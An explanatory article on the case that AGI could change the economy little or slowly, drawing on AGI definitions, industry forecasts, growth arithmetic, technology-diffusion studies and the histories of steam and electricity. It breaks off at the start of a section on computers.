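# Could reaching AGI change little? The case for small or slow economic effects

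## What is claimed when people say AGI could change little

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people across most tasks. People who forecast its arrival usually also predict economic upheaval, such as growth at several times the normal rate or mass unemployment. Some economists and computer scientists accept that AI may reach that level but expect output, work and daily life to change slowly or modestly. They argue from the history of earlier technologies, the theory of economic growth and, increasingly, what has happened since capable AI went on sale.

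People who say AGI could change little can cite events from the autumn of 2026. On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, a new model from OpenAI (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Two months later Alex Imas, an economist who studies AGI at Google DeepMind, wrote that the abilities of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had grown exponentially while the broader economy seemed "almost remarkably unchanged". If both are right, AGI can arrive without changing the economy much, at least for a while.

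### Late, capped or hidden

A person who says that AGI could change little may be making any of three claims, and writers often slide between them.

The effects may come late, because firms have to build products around the technology, train people to use them and reorganize the work, which takes years or decades however good the models are. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) take roughly this position. They call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and decline to argue about the economy of 2080 or 2100, but they think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years.

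Or the effects may be permanently limited. If some necessary tasks stay slow and expensive, making all the others cheap can increase output only up to a limit, even in the long run.

Alternatively, the effects may be large but not show up in the statistics. Suppose a free chatbot answers a question that an accountant would have charged $200 to answer. The person gets the answer and keeps the $200, but the national accounts record one fewer accountant's fee. Moll and Imas also note that official output figures may not fully capture what people gain from AI.

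Unremarkable statistics in 2026 fit all three claims, but they have different implications. If the effects are late, growth should pick up once firms have reorganised. If a ceiling limits them, growth should stay ordinary or rise a little and level off. If they are hidden, better measurement should already reveal them.

People who think AGI is still far off would also expect a quiet economy, without needing a theory of adoption. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg, for *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked GPT-5.6, which was not the model Huang was praising, to move his old playlists from one music service to another. It managed, but he had to supervise it for three hours. If Halperin is right, the statistics of 2026 can show only how much firms have gained from the weaker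 systems that exist, not what AGI does to an economy.

The claim also doesn't predict how AI shares will perform. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's stock fell 2% while CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, rose 15%. Halperin told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things to settle the matter, because the two leading AI laboratories are private companies and competition could leave the industry useful but not very profitable, as it did with ride-hailing. AI could therefore transform the economy and still ruin its investors, if customers keep most of the gains. Chip sales could also boom for years while national output barely moves. Halperin would look for signs of AGI in real interest rates instead.

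### What counts as AGI

Much of the disagreement about Huang's announcement was about what "AGI" means. Roytburg writes that Huang had earlier defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but did not mention that test in September. The critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage say AGI must have the abilities of a well-educated adult, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours.

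In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) sort definitions of AGI into three groups. Some describe a system's impact on the world. The best known of these is OpenAI's from 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others describe a system's internal workings, such as whether it understands causes, plans, and picks up new skills as people do. Most describe behaviour in controlled settings, which in practice means test scores. For example, a question about human-machine parity on the forecasting site Metaculus depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

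Suppose a model beats every doctor on every medical examination, but it cannot learn from one week's work to the next unless its makers retrain it, and the law forbids it to run trials on patients. It is AGI if the test is exam scores, but probably not if the test is how it works internally, since it does not learn as people do. It also falls short as a medical researcher under OpenAI's definition, because running trials is part of the job. If a parliament changed the law, the model would immediately come closer to meeting that definition without any change to the model itself.

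What "AGI has arrived" implies therefore depends on how AGI is defined. If the definition rests on test scores, the statement implies nothing about the economy, and it is easy to accept that AGI could change little. Under OpenAI's definition, as Narayanan and Kapoor read it, the statement means that machines are outperforming people at most paid work. That is a claim about the economy, so adding that little has changed comes close to contradicting it.

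Narayanan and Kapoor go further and call it a category error to test for OpenAI's kind of AGI in a laboratory, because they think it describes the state of the world and not a property of a system. That seems too strong. A lorry can haul more than a horse before anybody has bought a lorry, and "outperform" can describe an ability in the same way. Their better point is that nobody can imitate a real workplace well enough to find out in advance what a system could do there. This makes the ability hard to know about, but not meaningless. The case for small effects depends on the ability being meaningful, because it starts from the assumption that the ability exists.

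Whether the tasks include physical ones matters as much. Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher whose essay *Situational Awareness* became a standard statement of the fast view. *Retrospective Book Review* explains that he uses AGI to mean the automation of everything an AI researcher does, which requires no physical skills. An economy could have AGI in that sense and still depend on people for roofing, nursing and freight.

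### Why AGI might not be a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on a contrast between AGI and the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, had a true milestone to aim at because the result was observable and its effects were immediate. The explosion was unmistakable, and the bomb contributed to a quick end to the Second World War and then reordered world politics.

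They expect AGI to have neither property. On observability, they point to o3, then a new OpenAI model. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others thought it was a marginal improvement. They guess that people disagreed because they judge a general system by the field they know, and the gap between general ability and useful work varies by field. Huang and his critics had the same disagreement in 2026 over a much stronger model.

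On immediate effects, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI changes an economy only as far as people adopt it. Adoption requires developing useful products, training workers, reorganising firms, and settling laws and norms, which took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. They also argue that sudden mass joblessness would not follow, because once machines make a task cheap, people shift to tasks that machines do not yet do. In their view, a company's announcement that it has built AGI therefore gives businesses and governments nothing to act on, and people could tell which system had mattered only in hindsight.

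They also distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do on a given task, from its power, which is what people permit it to do in the world. A model may be able to design a clinical trial, but people decide whether it can order the drugs and enrol the patients. They draw this distinction when discussing safety, but it also applies to economics, because a system that isn't allowed to act produces less than one that is.

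These arguments concern how suddenly AGI would affect the economy more than how large the effects would be. The Industrial Revolution did not start on a particular date, and Narayanan and Kapoor say annual growth during it averaged below 3%, but it transformed the world because that growth continued for decades. They do not deny that AGI could do something similar. On whether it might eventually bring 10% growth a year, they answer "Maybe", then raise the doubts that the weakest sector would hold back the rest and that steam power alone would not have given the Roman Empire an industrial revolution. They also accept that AI systems able to improve themselves without limit could have abrupt effects, although they think the usual definitions of AGI do not capture that possibility.

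Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disagrees that AGI could arrive unnoticed. His preferred image is a "country of geniuses in a data center", a vast number of AI systems working at the level of the best human minds. "We would know it", he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, and so would everyone in Washington. The disagreement is partly about definition, since a country of geniuses is a far higher bar than o3. Amodei accepts much of the argument about diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households once it exists. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but he allows one or two years, perhaps even five, between the arrival of his geniuses and trillions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic buys computing power with that delay in mind. If it bought on the assumption of immediate demand and the demand came a year late,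 he said, the company would go bankrupt. Amodei thus disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether the delay would last years or decades.

### What the growth rates mean

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Economists correct it for inflation and often divide it by population, which gives a rough measure of average income. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and it can rise while GDP does not. If machines let everyone produce the same amount in half the time, and everyone then works half as many hours, productivity doubles and GDP stays the same. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth in output left over after accounting for any extra labour and capital, and economists often read it as a measure of technical progress.

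Growth compounds, so at a yearly rate *g*, income after *n* years is (1 + *g*)ⁿ times what it was. Moll and Imas advise people to start from the income level they expect, say 15 years out, and work back to the rate. To double income in 15 years, *g* must be 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7%. To multiply it by ten, *g* must be 10^(1/15) − 1, or 16.6%. Advanced economies usually grow by about 2% a year.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
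|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Anyone who expects both a slow start and a huge result by 2041 must also expect very fast growth after the slow start. If growth stays at 2% for five years, doubling by year 15 requires 6.1% a year for the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires almost 25%.

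Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth per person in the leading economies has held steady at about 2% a year for 150 years. But growth in world output has sped up enormously over the past 10,000 years, so growth need not stay steady. Davidson defines "explosive growth" as world output rising by more than 30% a year. Moll and Imas agree that this is possible in theory, because a textbook growth model with seemingly reasonable numbers produces an explosion once machines replace labour. They doubt that the model's assumptions will all hold in practice. Automation would have to be fast and economy-wide, people would have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines now made cheaply, and somebody would have to buy the extra output and invest to produce it. The economy would also have to escape damage from AI-driven cyberattacks, and AI would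 have to automate research well enough to speed up technological progress.

### Disappointing by whose standard

Moll and Imas offer growth of 4 to 5% as a reasonable baseline, and they call it massive. It would more than double the usual rate. It is "little" only compared with what some people in the industry have predicted.

The highest figure that Moll and Imas cite is 100% a year, their reading of a widely shared post by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, about "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They also quote a lower forecast from Aschenbrenner, who wrote that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". According to AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness*, a summary of his essay, he ties explosive growth to superintelligence and a "robot revolution", with machines doing physical as well as mental work. His forecast is therefore not for AGI in his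 own narrow sense, or for software alone.

Amodei is usually cited for 10 to 15% growth. In the New York Times interview *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, from February 2026, he said that AI might bring growth in the developed world to "something like 10 or 15 percent", then widened the range to "Five, 10, 15" and added that no science exists for such numbers. He told Patel 10 to 20% the same month. In the New York Times interview, he reasoned roughly that if the AI industry adds a trillion dollars of revenue a year and American GDP is 20 or 30 trillion, growth must rise by a few percentage points. This reasoning is shaky because AI services bought by a bank count toward GDP only through what the bank goes on to produce, and part of the trillion may replace money the bank used to spend on something else. His estimate could also be too low, if the bank gains more than it pays. His colleague Jack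 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted only 3 to 5% in *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed growth as a test of AGI rather than forecasting it. He told Patel in February 2025 that companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone is "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%". Just before that, he had given a lower figure for rich countries, 5% after inflation. The sceptics' baseline of 4 to 5% would come very close to meeting it. Moll and Imas have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033, so they would win even if growth reached 14%.

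Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that AGI could change little. At Davos in January 2024 he said that AGI "will change the world much less than we all think" and would also change jobs much less than expected, according to VentureBeat's *In Davos, Sam Altman softens tone on AGI* (2024). He said people would "freak out for two weeks" and then get on with their lives. That December he predicted that AGI would come sooner than most people expect and "matter much less", though he added that things would grow faster, according to *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* (2024). As that title suggests, AGI could matter less if the term were defined less demandingly. In 2026 he admitted that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected by then, according to Complex's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Reverses Course on AI*.

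All of these men have a stake in what they say about AGI. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's charter excluded AGI from the company's licensing terms with Microsoft. Both Altman and Nadella therefore had commercial reasons in 2024 to play down its arrival. Their remarks show what the industry has led people to expect, but the case for small or slow effects has to rest on the argument that follows.

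1. **Capability is not use.** A model that can do a task adds nothing to output until somebody puts it to work on that task.
2. **Use spreads slowly.** Firms need products, trained staff and new ways of working, and past technologies took decades to get them. Together with the first premise this makes the effects late. It sets no limit on how large they finally become.
3. **Tasks that AI does not do limit output.** When most steps in a process become cheap and fast, the remaining ones decide how much comes out at the end. This is the source of the ceiling, and it needs some such tasks to remain.
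4. **Organisations and rules keep some tasks unautomated.** They do so even where AI could do the work, because somebody must answer for the result, or the law requires a person, or customers want one. A rule that lasts ten years only delays the effects; to cap them it has to stay.
5. **So the effects of AGI are late or small.** They are late if only the first two premises hold, and small for as long as the third and fourth hold as well.

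## Why adoption takes longer than invention

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three steps between a new AI model and its economic effects, each of which moves at its own speed: inventing a method, such as the large language model, turning it into applications that people can buy, and people deciding to adopt those applications.

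### From a language model to a law firm

A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, uses legal research to illustrate the steps from invention to adoption. A laboratory creates a new language model, a company builds a research tool on it, and somebody then has to persuade large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool.

High exam scores make it easy to underestimate the work of turning a model into a useful tool. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers on the American bar exam. But lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, as Narayanan points out in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank that shares the essay's title. A legal research tool has to find the relevant cases without inventing any.

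Suppose the company manages this, and a few lawyers at a large firm start using the tool to search and summarise. The firm will then count as an adopter in surveys, though most of its work goes on as before. The larger gains come later, if partners come to rely on the tool in court, train junior lawyers differently and perhaps stop charging by the hour. Narayanan calls this last stage adaptation. He gives each stage its own measure: benchmarks for the model, studies of whether the product improves people's work, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for adaptation.

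### First use and deep use

Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, with a few users at first, then a rush, then a trickle of latecomers. The standard formula is the logistic:

share of adopters at time *t* = *K* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

Here *K* is the share that eventually adopts, *b* sets the speed of adoption, and *a* sets the curve's position in time. Adoption is fastest when the share reaches half of *K*, and going from 10% to 90% of *K* takes about 4.4/*b* years.

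Stokey (2021), in *Technology diffusion*, reviews two classic studies of adoption curves. Zvi Griliches studied hybrid corn in 132 farming districts across 31 American states. A logistic curve closely fitted the share of land planted with hybrid seed in every district, and farmers switched faster where the hybrids gave them a bigger advantage. Edwin Mansfield followed 12 innovations among large firms in coal, steel, brewing and railways. Half the firms took an average of 7.8 years to adopt an innovation, with a range of 0.9 to 15 years. In many cases diffusion took 20 years or more.

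These curves measure the number of users, so they can overstate how much a technology is used. Comin and Mestieri (2014) point out in *Technology Diffusion* that such data count a company as an adopter whether one of its workers uses the technology or all of them do. Economists call the number of users the extensive margin and the amount each one uses the intensive margin. For example, card payments per person equal the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the number of payments per cardholder.

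How intensively a country uses a technology can matter more than when the technology arrives. According to research that Comin and Mestieri cite, differences in how intensively cotton mills used their spindles and looms explained most of the productivity gap between countries around 1910. The logistic S-curve also fits much less well once economists count intensity. It described the data poorly in 53% of the 3,921 technology-country combinations that researchers could test.

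### How long earlier technologies took

To compare delays across many technologies, Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when each country adopted a technology, even where nobody had recorded the first user. They plotted the logarithm of each technology's use over time. The curves for different countries have much the same shape, climbing steeply after the technology arrives and flattening later. If a country's curve is still steep when America's has flattened, the technology probably reached that country later. So they took the shape from American data, slid it sideways until it fitted each other country's data, and read off the implied year of adoption. The adoption lag is the time from the invention to that year.

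One example is steam and motor merchant ships, whose invention is dated to an American steamboat patent of 1788. The estimated adoption dates are 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, Comin and Hobijn found an average adoption lag of 47 years and a median of 35. The average is 45 years in the version they published in 2010. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, covered 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 42 years. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo then added mobile networks and green energy in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), and found an average of 41. The overall average has barely changed across these studies, but the lag varies enormously between technologies,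 as a selection from Fink and colleagues shows.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Adoption lags have been shortening for two centuries. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster if it was invented ten years later. The trend was about as strong before 1950 as after, so computers did not start it. Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend lines imply that the typical lag fell from about 37 years for a technology invented in 1820 to 11 years for one invented in 1983 in Western countries, and from about 79 years to 14 in the rest of the world.

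Intensive use has not spread in the same way. Comin and Mestieri estimate that the average non-Western country uses a technology about half as intensively as Western countries do, and that the gap is wider for newer technologies than for older ones. Fink and colleagues find that the gap has closed for mobile networks, but they count the people who live within reach of a network, which is closer to availability than to use.

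The 42-year average is a bad forecast for AGI because most of the countries in it are poor, and the argument about AGI is mostly about how fast rich economies will respond. Fink and colleagues also date solar power from the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, so its 56-year lag includes the decades engineers spent making it affordable. People who ask what happens after AGI exists are counting from a much later stage of the technology's development. But these lags end when a country begins to use a technology seriously, so they leave out the years in which use deepens. Mansfield's figure of 7.8 years for half of the large firms in an American industry to adopt a technology may be a better guide to the first part of the delay.

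### Why firms take so long

People can learn much of what they need to know about a new tool only by using it. In one family of diffusion models, news of a profitable technology spreads from users to non-users like an infection, so it spreads slowly while there are few users. Manufacturers learn from use as well. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor, compares the chess program AlphaZero with Waymo's driverless cars. AlphaZero became better than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars needed painstaking field trials, and their development goes back some 20 years. At one point the cars crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another, a problem engineers discovered only because the cars were operating in the real world.

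Adoption also has a fixed cost, which a firm pays no matter how much it uses the technology. In Comin and Hobijn's model, a producer pays this cost up front and adopts once the expected profits cover it, so higher costs mean longer lags. Suppose a legal research tool costs $200,000 to set up and saves $5,000 a year per lawyer. A firm with 500 lawyers recovers the money in about a month, while a firm with 10 lawyers needs four years. Consistent with this model, Mansfield's data show that innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and more slowly when they required a larger investment relative to the firm's assets.

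Old equipment can delay the adoption of new equipment if it still does the job cheaply. American farmers could buy tractors from 1910, but tractors replaced horses and mules only gradually between 1920 and 1960. This long puzzled economists, because tractor prices had fallen most steeply before 1920. Stokey reports Manuelli and Seshadri's explanation that tractors mainly save labour, and that wages stayed roughly flat until the mid-1930s. Once wages rose sharply, tractors paid for themselves. AI adoption could be slowed in the same way if AI pushes down the wages of the people it competes with, since employers would then have less reason to replace them. There is weaker evidence that owning old machines in itself slows adoption. Mansfield found an effect in the expected direction, but it was not statistically significant.

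A firm may also buy the new technology and gain little because it keeps its old way of working, as many factories did when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. Redesigning the work is hard partly because much of the knowledge of how an organisation runs is in people's heads. A law firm may never have written down which clients want a phone call before a letter, or which partner's drafts need a second look. Someone has to discover these habits and decide which still make sense.

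Adoption is sometimes slow because no version of the product suits the user yet. Breeders had to develop a separate corn hybrid for each locality, and seed companies went first to places with many customers and places near the markets they already served. Hybrids covered 10% of corn land in parts of Iowa and Illinois by 1935, but parts of Alabama reached that share only in 1949. For much of the time in between, farmers there had no suitable seed to buy. A general AI model may likewise need a lot of adaptation before it is useful to a small trade with its own forms, software and vocabulary.

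Rapid progress gives buyers a reason to wait. Stokey notes that an innovation usually gets better and cheaper to adopt as more people use it. Suppose an AI system costs a firm $100,000 to install this year, will cost $50,000 next year, and would save the firm $30,000 a year. By waiting a year, the firm saves $50,000 and gives up $30,000, so it should wait. If the system would save $80,000 a year, the firm should buy now. The incentive to wait therefore explains slow adoption of a moderately useful tool much better than slow adoption of AGI, unless the setup costs are very large.

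### What a long lag does to very fast growth

The economist Tom Cunningham replies in *Taking AGI Literally*, a 2026 draft post, that even a 20-year lag would hardly matter. By AGI he means AI that can do every task a human can, including physical work through robots. He assumes that potential output, which is what the economy could produce if it made full use of AI, then doubles every year. He also assumes that actual output catches up with a half-life of 20 years, meaning that half of any given gap would close in 20 years. This is equivalent to closing about 3.5% of the remaining gap each year (ln 2 / 20 ≈ 0.035).

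If potential output doubles every year, after five years it is 32 times its starting level. Closing 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output at that point adds more than the entire original economy. Cunningham concludes that actual output would already be well above twice its starting level and would roughly double every year from then on.

The sums bear this out if the gap is the plain difference between potential and actual output. Set both to 1 at the start, and let potential output double before the economy closes 3.5% of the gap each year:

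- Year 1: 1 + 0.035 × (2 − 1) = 1.035
- Year 2: 1.035 + 0.035 × (4 − 1.035) = 1.139
- Year 5: 1.891 + 0.035 × (32 − 1.891) = 2.94

But there are other ways to model a lag of about 20 years, and Cunningham does not work through them. One is to treat the gap as a ratio, which means working in logarithms. It is simplest to count in doublings. Potential output is one doubling above its start after one year and five doublings after five years. Actual output closes 3.5% of the distance each year:

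- Year 1: 0 + 0.035 × (1 − 0) = 0.035 doublings
- Year 2: 0.035 + 0.035 × (2 − 0.035) = 0.104 doublings
- Year 5: 0.338 + 0.035 × (5 − 0.338) = 0.501 doublings

Output grows by about 40% in five years (2^0.501 is 1.42), whereas under Cunningham's method it almost triples. Alternatively, the delay could be fixed, so that output each year equals potential output 20 years earlier. Then AI has no effect on output for 20 years, after which output starts doubling every year.

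| Year | Potential output | Actual output, gap as a difference | Actual output, gap in logarithms | Actual output, fixed 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 70 | 3.3 | 1 |

The results depend a little on timing. If potential output grows smoothly through each year and the gap closes continuously, the five-year figures are 2.3 and 1.3 instead of 2.9 and 1.4.

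The difference rule describes an economy in which 3.5% of firms, picked at random, install the latest AI each year, get its full benefit at once and can make up for what the other firms fail to produce. A few up-to-date firms soon account for most of the output. The logarithm rule describes an economy that spends a constant share of its income on each firm's product, so firms that adopt late hold back total output. Which rule is more accurate depends on how easily the output of fast adopters can replace that of slow ones.

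The diffusion research is some evidence against the difference rule. Comin and Hobijn, like Comin and Mestieri, measure lateness in years, as a sideways shift of the curve. In Comin and Hobijn's model, a country's productivity follows the frontier at a fixed delay. Under the difference rule, the delay instead shrinks as growth speeds up. An economy ends up about 22 years behind a frontier that grows by 2% a year, but only four years behind one that doubles every year. Under the logarithm rule, the delay settles at about 28 years in both cases.

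This evidence is not decisive. At 2% growth, 22 years and 28 years are hard to tell apart, and nobody has observed a frontier that doubles annually. A strict fixed delay cannot be quite right either, because S-curves start with a few early users, not with 20 years of no use at all. The logarithm rule seems the best of the three, probably with a faster rate of catching up for a modern technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by 4% a year on average, close to Cunningham's 3.5%, although it measured how countries catch up with one another. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

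If potential output doubles every year, growth is not modest even under the logarithm rule. It reaches 12% in the fifth year and 23% in the tenth, well beyond what Moll and Imas consider likely. If potential output instead grows by 30% a year, the rate above which Davidson calls growth explosive, the same rule gives growth of about 4% in the fifth year and 8% in the tenth. Slow adoption can thus keep growth in single digits for a decade even if AI is very powerful, but not if it doubles potential output every year, as Cunningham assumes. His case depends on that assumption at least as much as on his rule for the lag.

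### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

All these lags come from technologies that could not help with their own installation, and most needed new wires, roads or machines. AI arrives over existing networks. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* notes that the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, whereas ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. This fits an older finding by Comin and Hobijn that countries adopt a technology faster if they have already adopted its predecessors.

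AI might also do some of the work of adoption. Second Thoughts suggests that AI could adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies forced employers to rearrange the job around them. Once one copy of a system had learned a trade, its owner could copy it a million times, along with its tacit knowledge. If cautious firms hold back, nimble startups or lightly regulated countries could outcompete them.

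This objection is strong against some causes of delay and weak against others. An AGI that writes software well could build and set up a research tool for a ten-lawyer firm for much less than $200,000, which would cut both the fixed cost and the wait for a product. If improvements arrived as automatic updates, buyers would have less reason to wait for next year's version. But a trial that depends on how patients, customers or courts respond would still have to wait for those responses, and removing old machinery would go faster only if AGI included capable robots. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue more generally that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

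Their other answer is that sign-ups are a poor measure of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Second Thoughts also quotes their doubts about a popular comparison, in which generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years while the personal computer reached only 20% within three. A computer was expensive and a chatbot is cheap or free, so buying a computer was probably a far bigger commitment than opening a chatbot account. If AI really can install itself, the hours of work that existing users hand over to it should rise much faster than they did with the computer.

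## What steam, electricity and computers are said to show

People who expect AI to change the economy slowly usually point to steam, electricity and computers as evidence of how a technology affects output once people use it, which adoption lags do not show. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because most of the economy uses them, they keep improving and they prompt further inventions. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), from the International Monetary Fund's magazine, covers their history, and Rinehart (2026) covered electricity's part of it in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee in June.

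Writers draw two lessons from this history. The first is that even a great invention takes decades to raise productivity, so AGI's effects would come late. The second is that such inventions leave long-run growth roughly where it was, so the effects would be small. The evidence for the first lesson is much better.

### Steam

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003) estimated how much steam added to British productivity after James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. He used growth accounting, which splits growth in output per worker by source. A new kind of machine can contribute when workers get more of the machines and when the machines become cheaper to run.

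For the first part, Crafts multiplied the growth of steam horsepower per worker by steam engines' share of national income. Between 1870 and 1910 that was 3.9% a year times 2.2%, or 0.09 percentage points a year. For the second part, he worked out what users saved as steam power became cheaper. Adjusted for inflation, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. On the 9.66 million horsepower in use by the end of the period, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which is about 0.05 points a year over 40 years. Together, the two parts show steam engines adding about 0.14 points a year to productivity growth. Crafts made similar estimates for railways, which at first depended wholly on steam.

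| Period | Steam engines | Railways | Total, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam thus had almost no measurable effect during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution. Crafts's working paper put the delay after Watt's engine at about 80 years, and the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), put it at about a hundred. Both figures are defensible, because steam's effect was largest from 81 to 101 years after Watt's patent. Most of that peak effect came from railways, a further invention that Watt's engine helped make possible.

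The delay was long mainly because early engines were expensive to run. Steam caught up with water power only in 1830, when engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. A horsepower of steam cost a textile mill near Manchester £20.4 a year in 1800 and the same in 1830. Engines working at higher pressure burned far less coal, and Cornish tin mines used them early in the century because coal was very expensive there. But they were not profitable in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. By 1870 the yearly cost of a horsepower had fallen to £8. Even then, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

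Crafts's figures leave out any wider gains, such as those from bigger factories and from related industries clustering in towns. He thinks these gains were probably larger after 1850 but negligible before then, partly because inventors had designed the famous textile machines for other sources of power. Counting them would strengthen the case that steam's effect came late, but weaken the case that it was small.

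### Electricity

Writers on AI tell the history of the electric factory more often than any other, and much of it comes from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

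Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with an electric motor in 1883. Many early users put a motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s some firms began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The last step was to put a motor on every machine, which did away with the shafts.

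This saved energy, but fuel or purchased power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs. The larger gains came from redesigning the factory. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes through the space that belts had occupied. When a motor failed, only one machine stopped. Manufacturers often reported 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers.

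Few factories could quickly put a motor on every machine. Doing so required five to seven times as much motor capacity as using one motor for a group of machines, toolmakers had to redesign their machines, and few owners wanted to scrap equipment that still worked. One shoe factory in Maine kept its drive shafts until 1962. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

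David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Damron's plant-level study, *Gains from factory electrification*, found that in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not.

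Electricity was only one cause of the surge in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe had ended and that industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had new reasons to save labour and to keep experienced workers. Investment was also high, so many firms were building new plants and could design them around the motor. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, used their earlier statistical work to estimate that putting a motor on each machine added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s, about half of the total acceleration. The 40-year delay usually cited between the first power stations and the productivity surge therefore depended partly on when wages rose and investment boomed.

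### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American total factor productivity (TFP) growth stayed near 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, then dropped to 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989, as companies were buying computers in large numbers.

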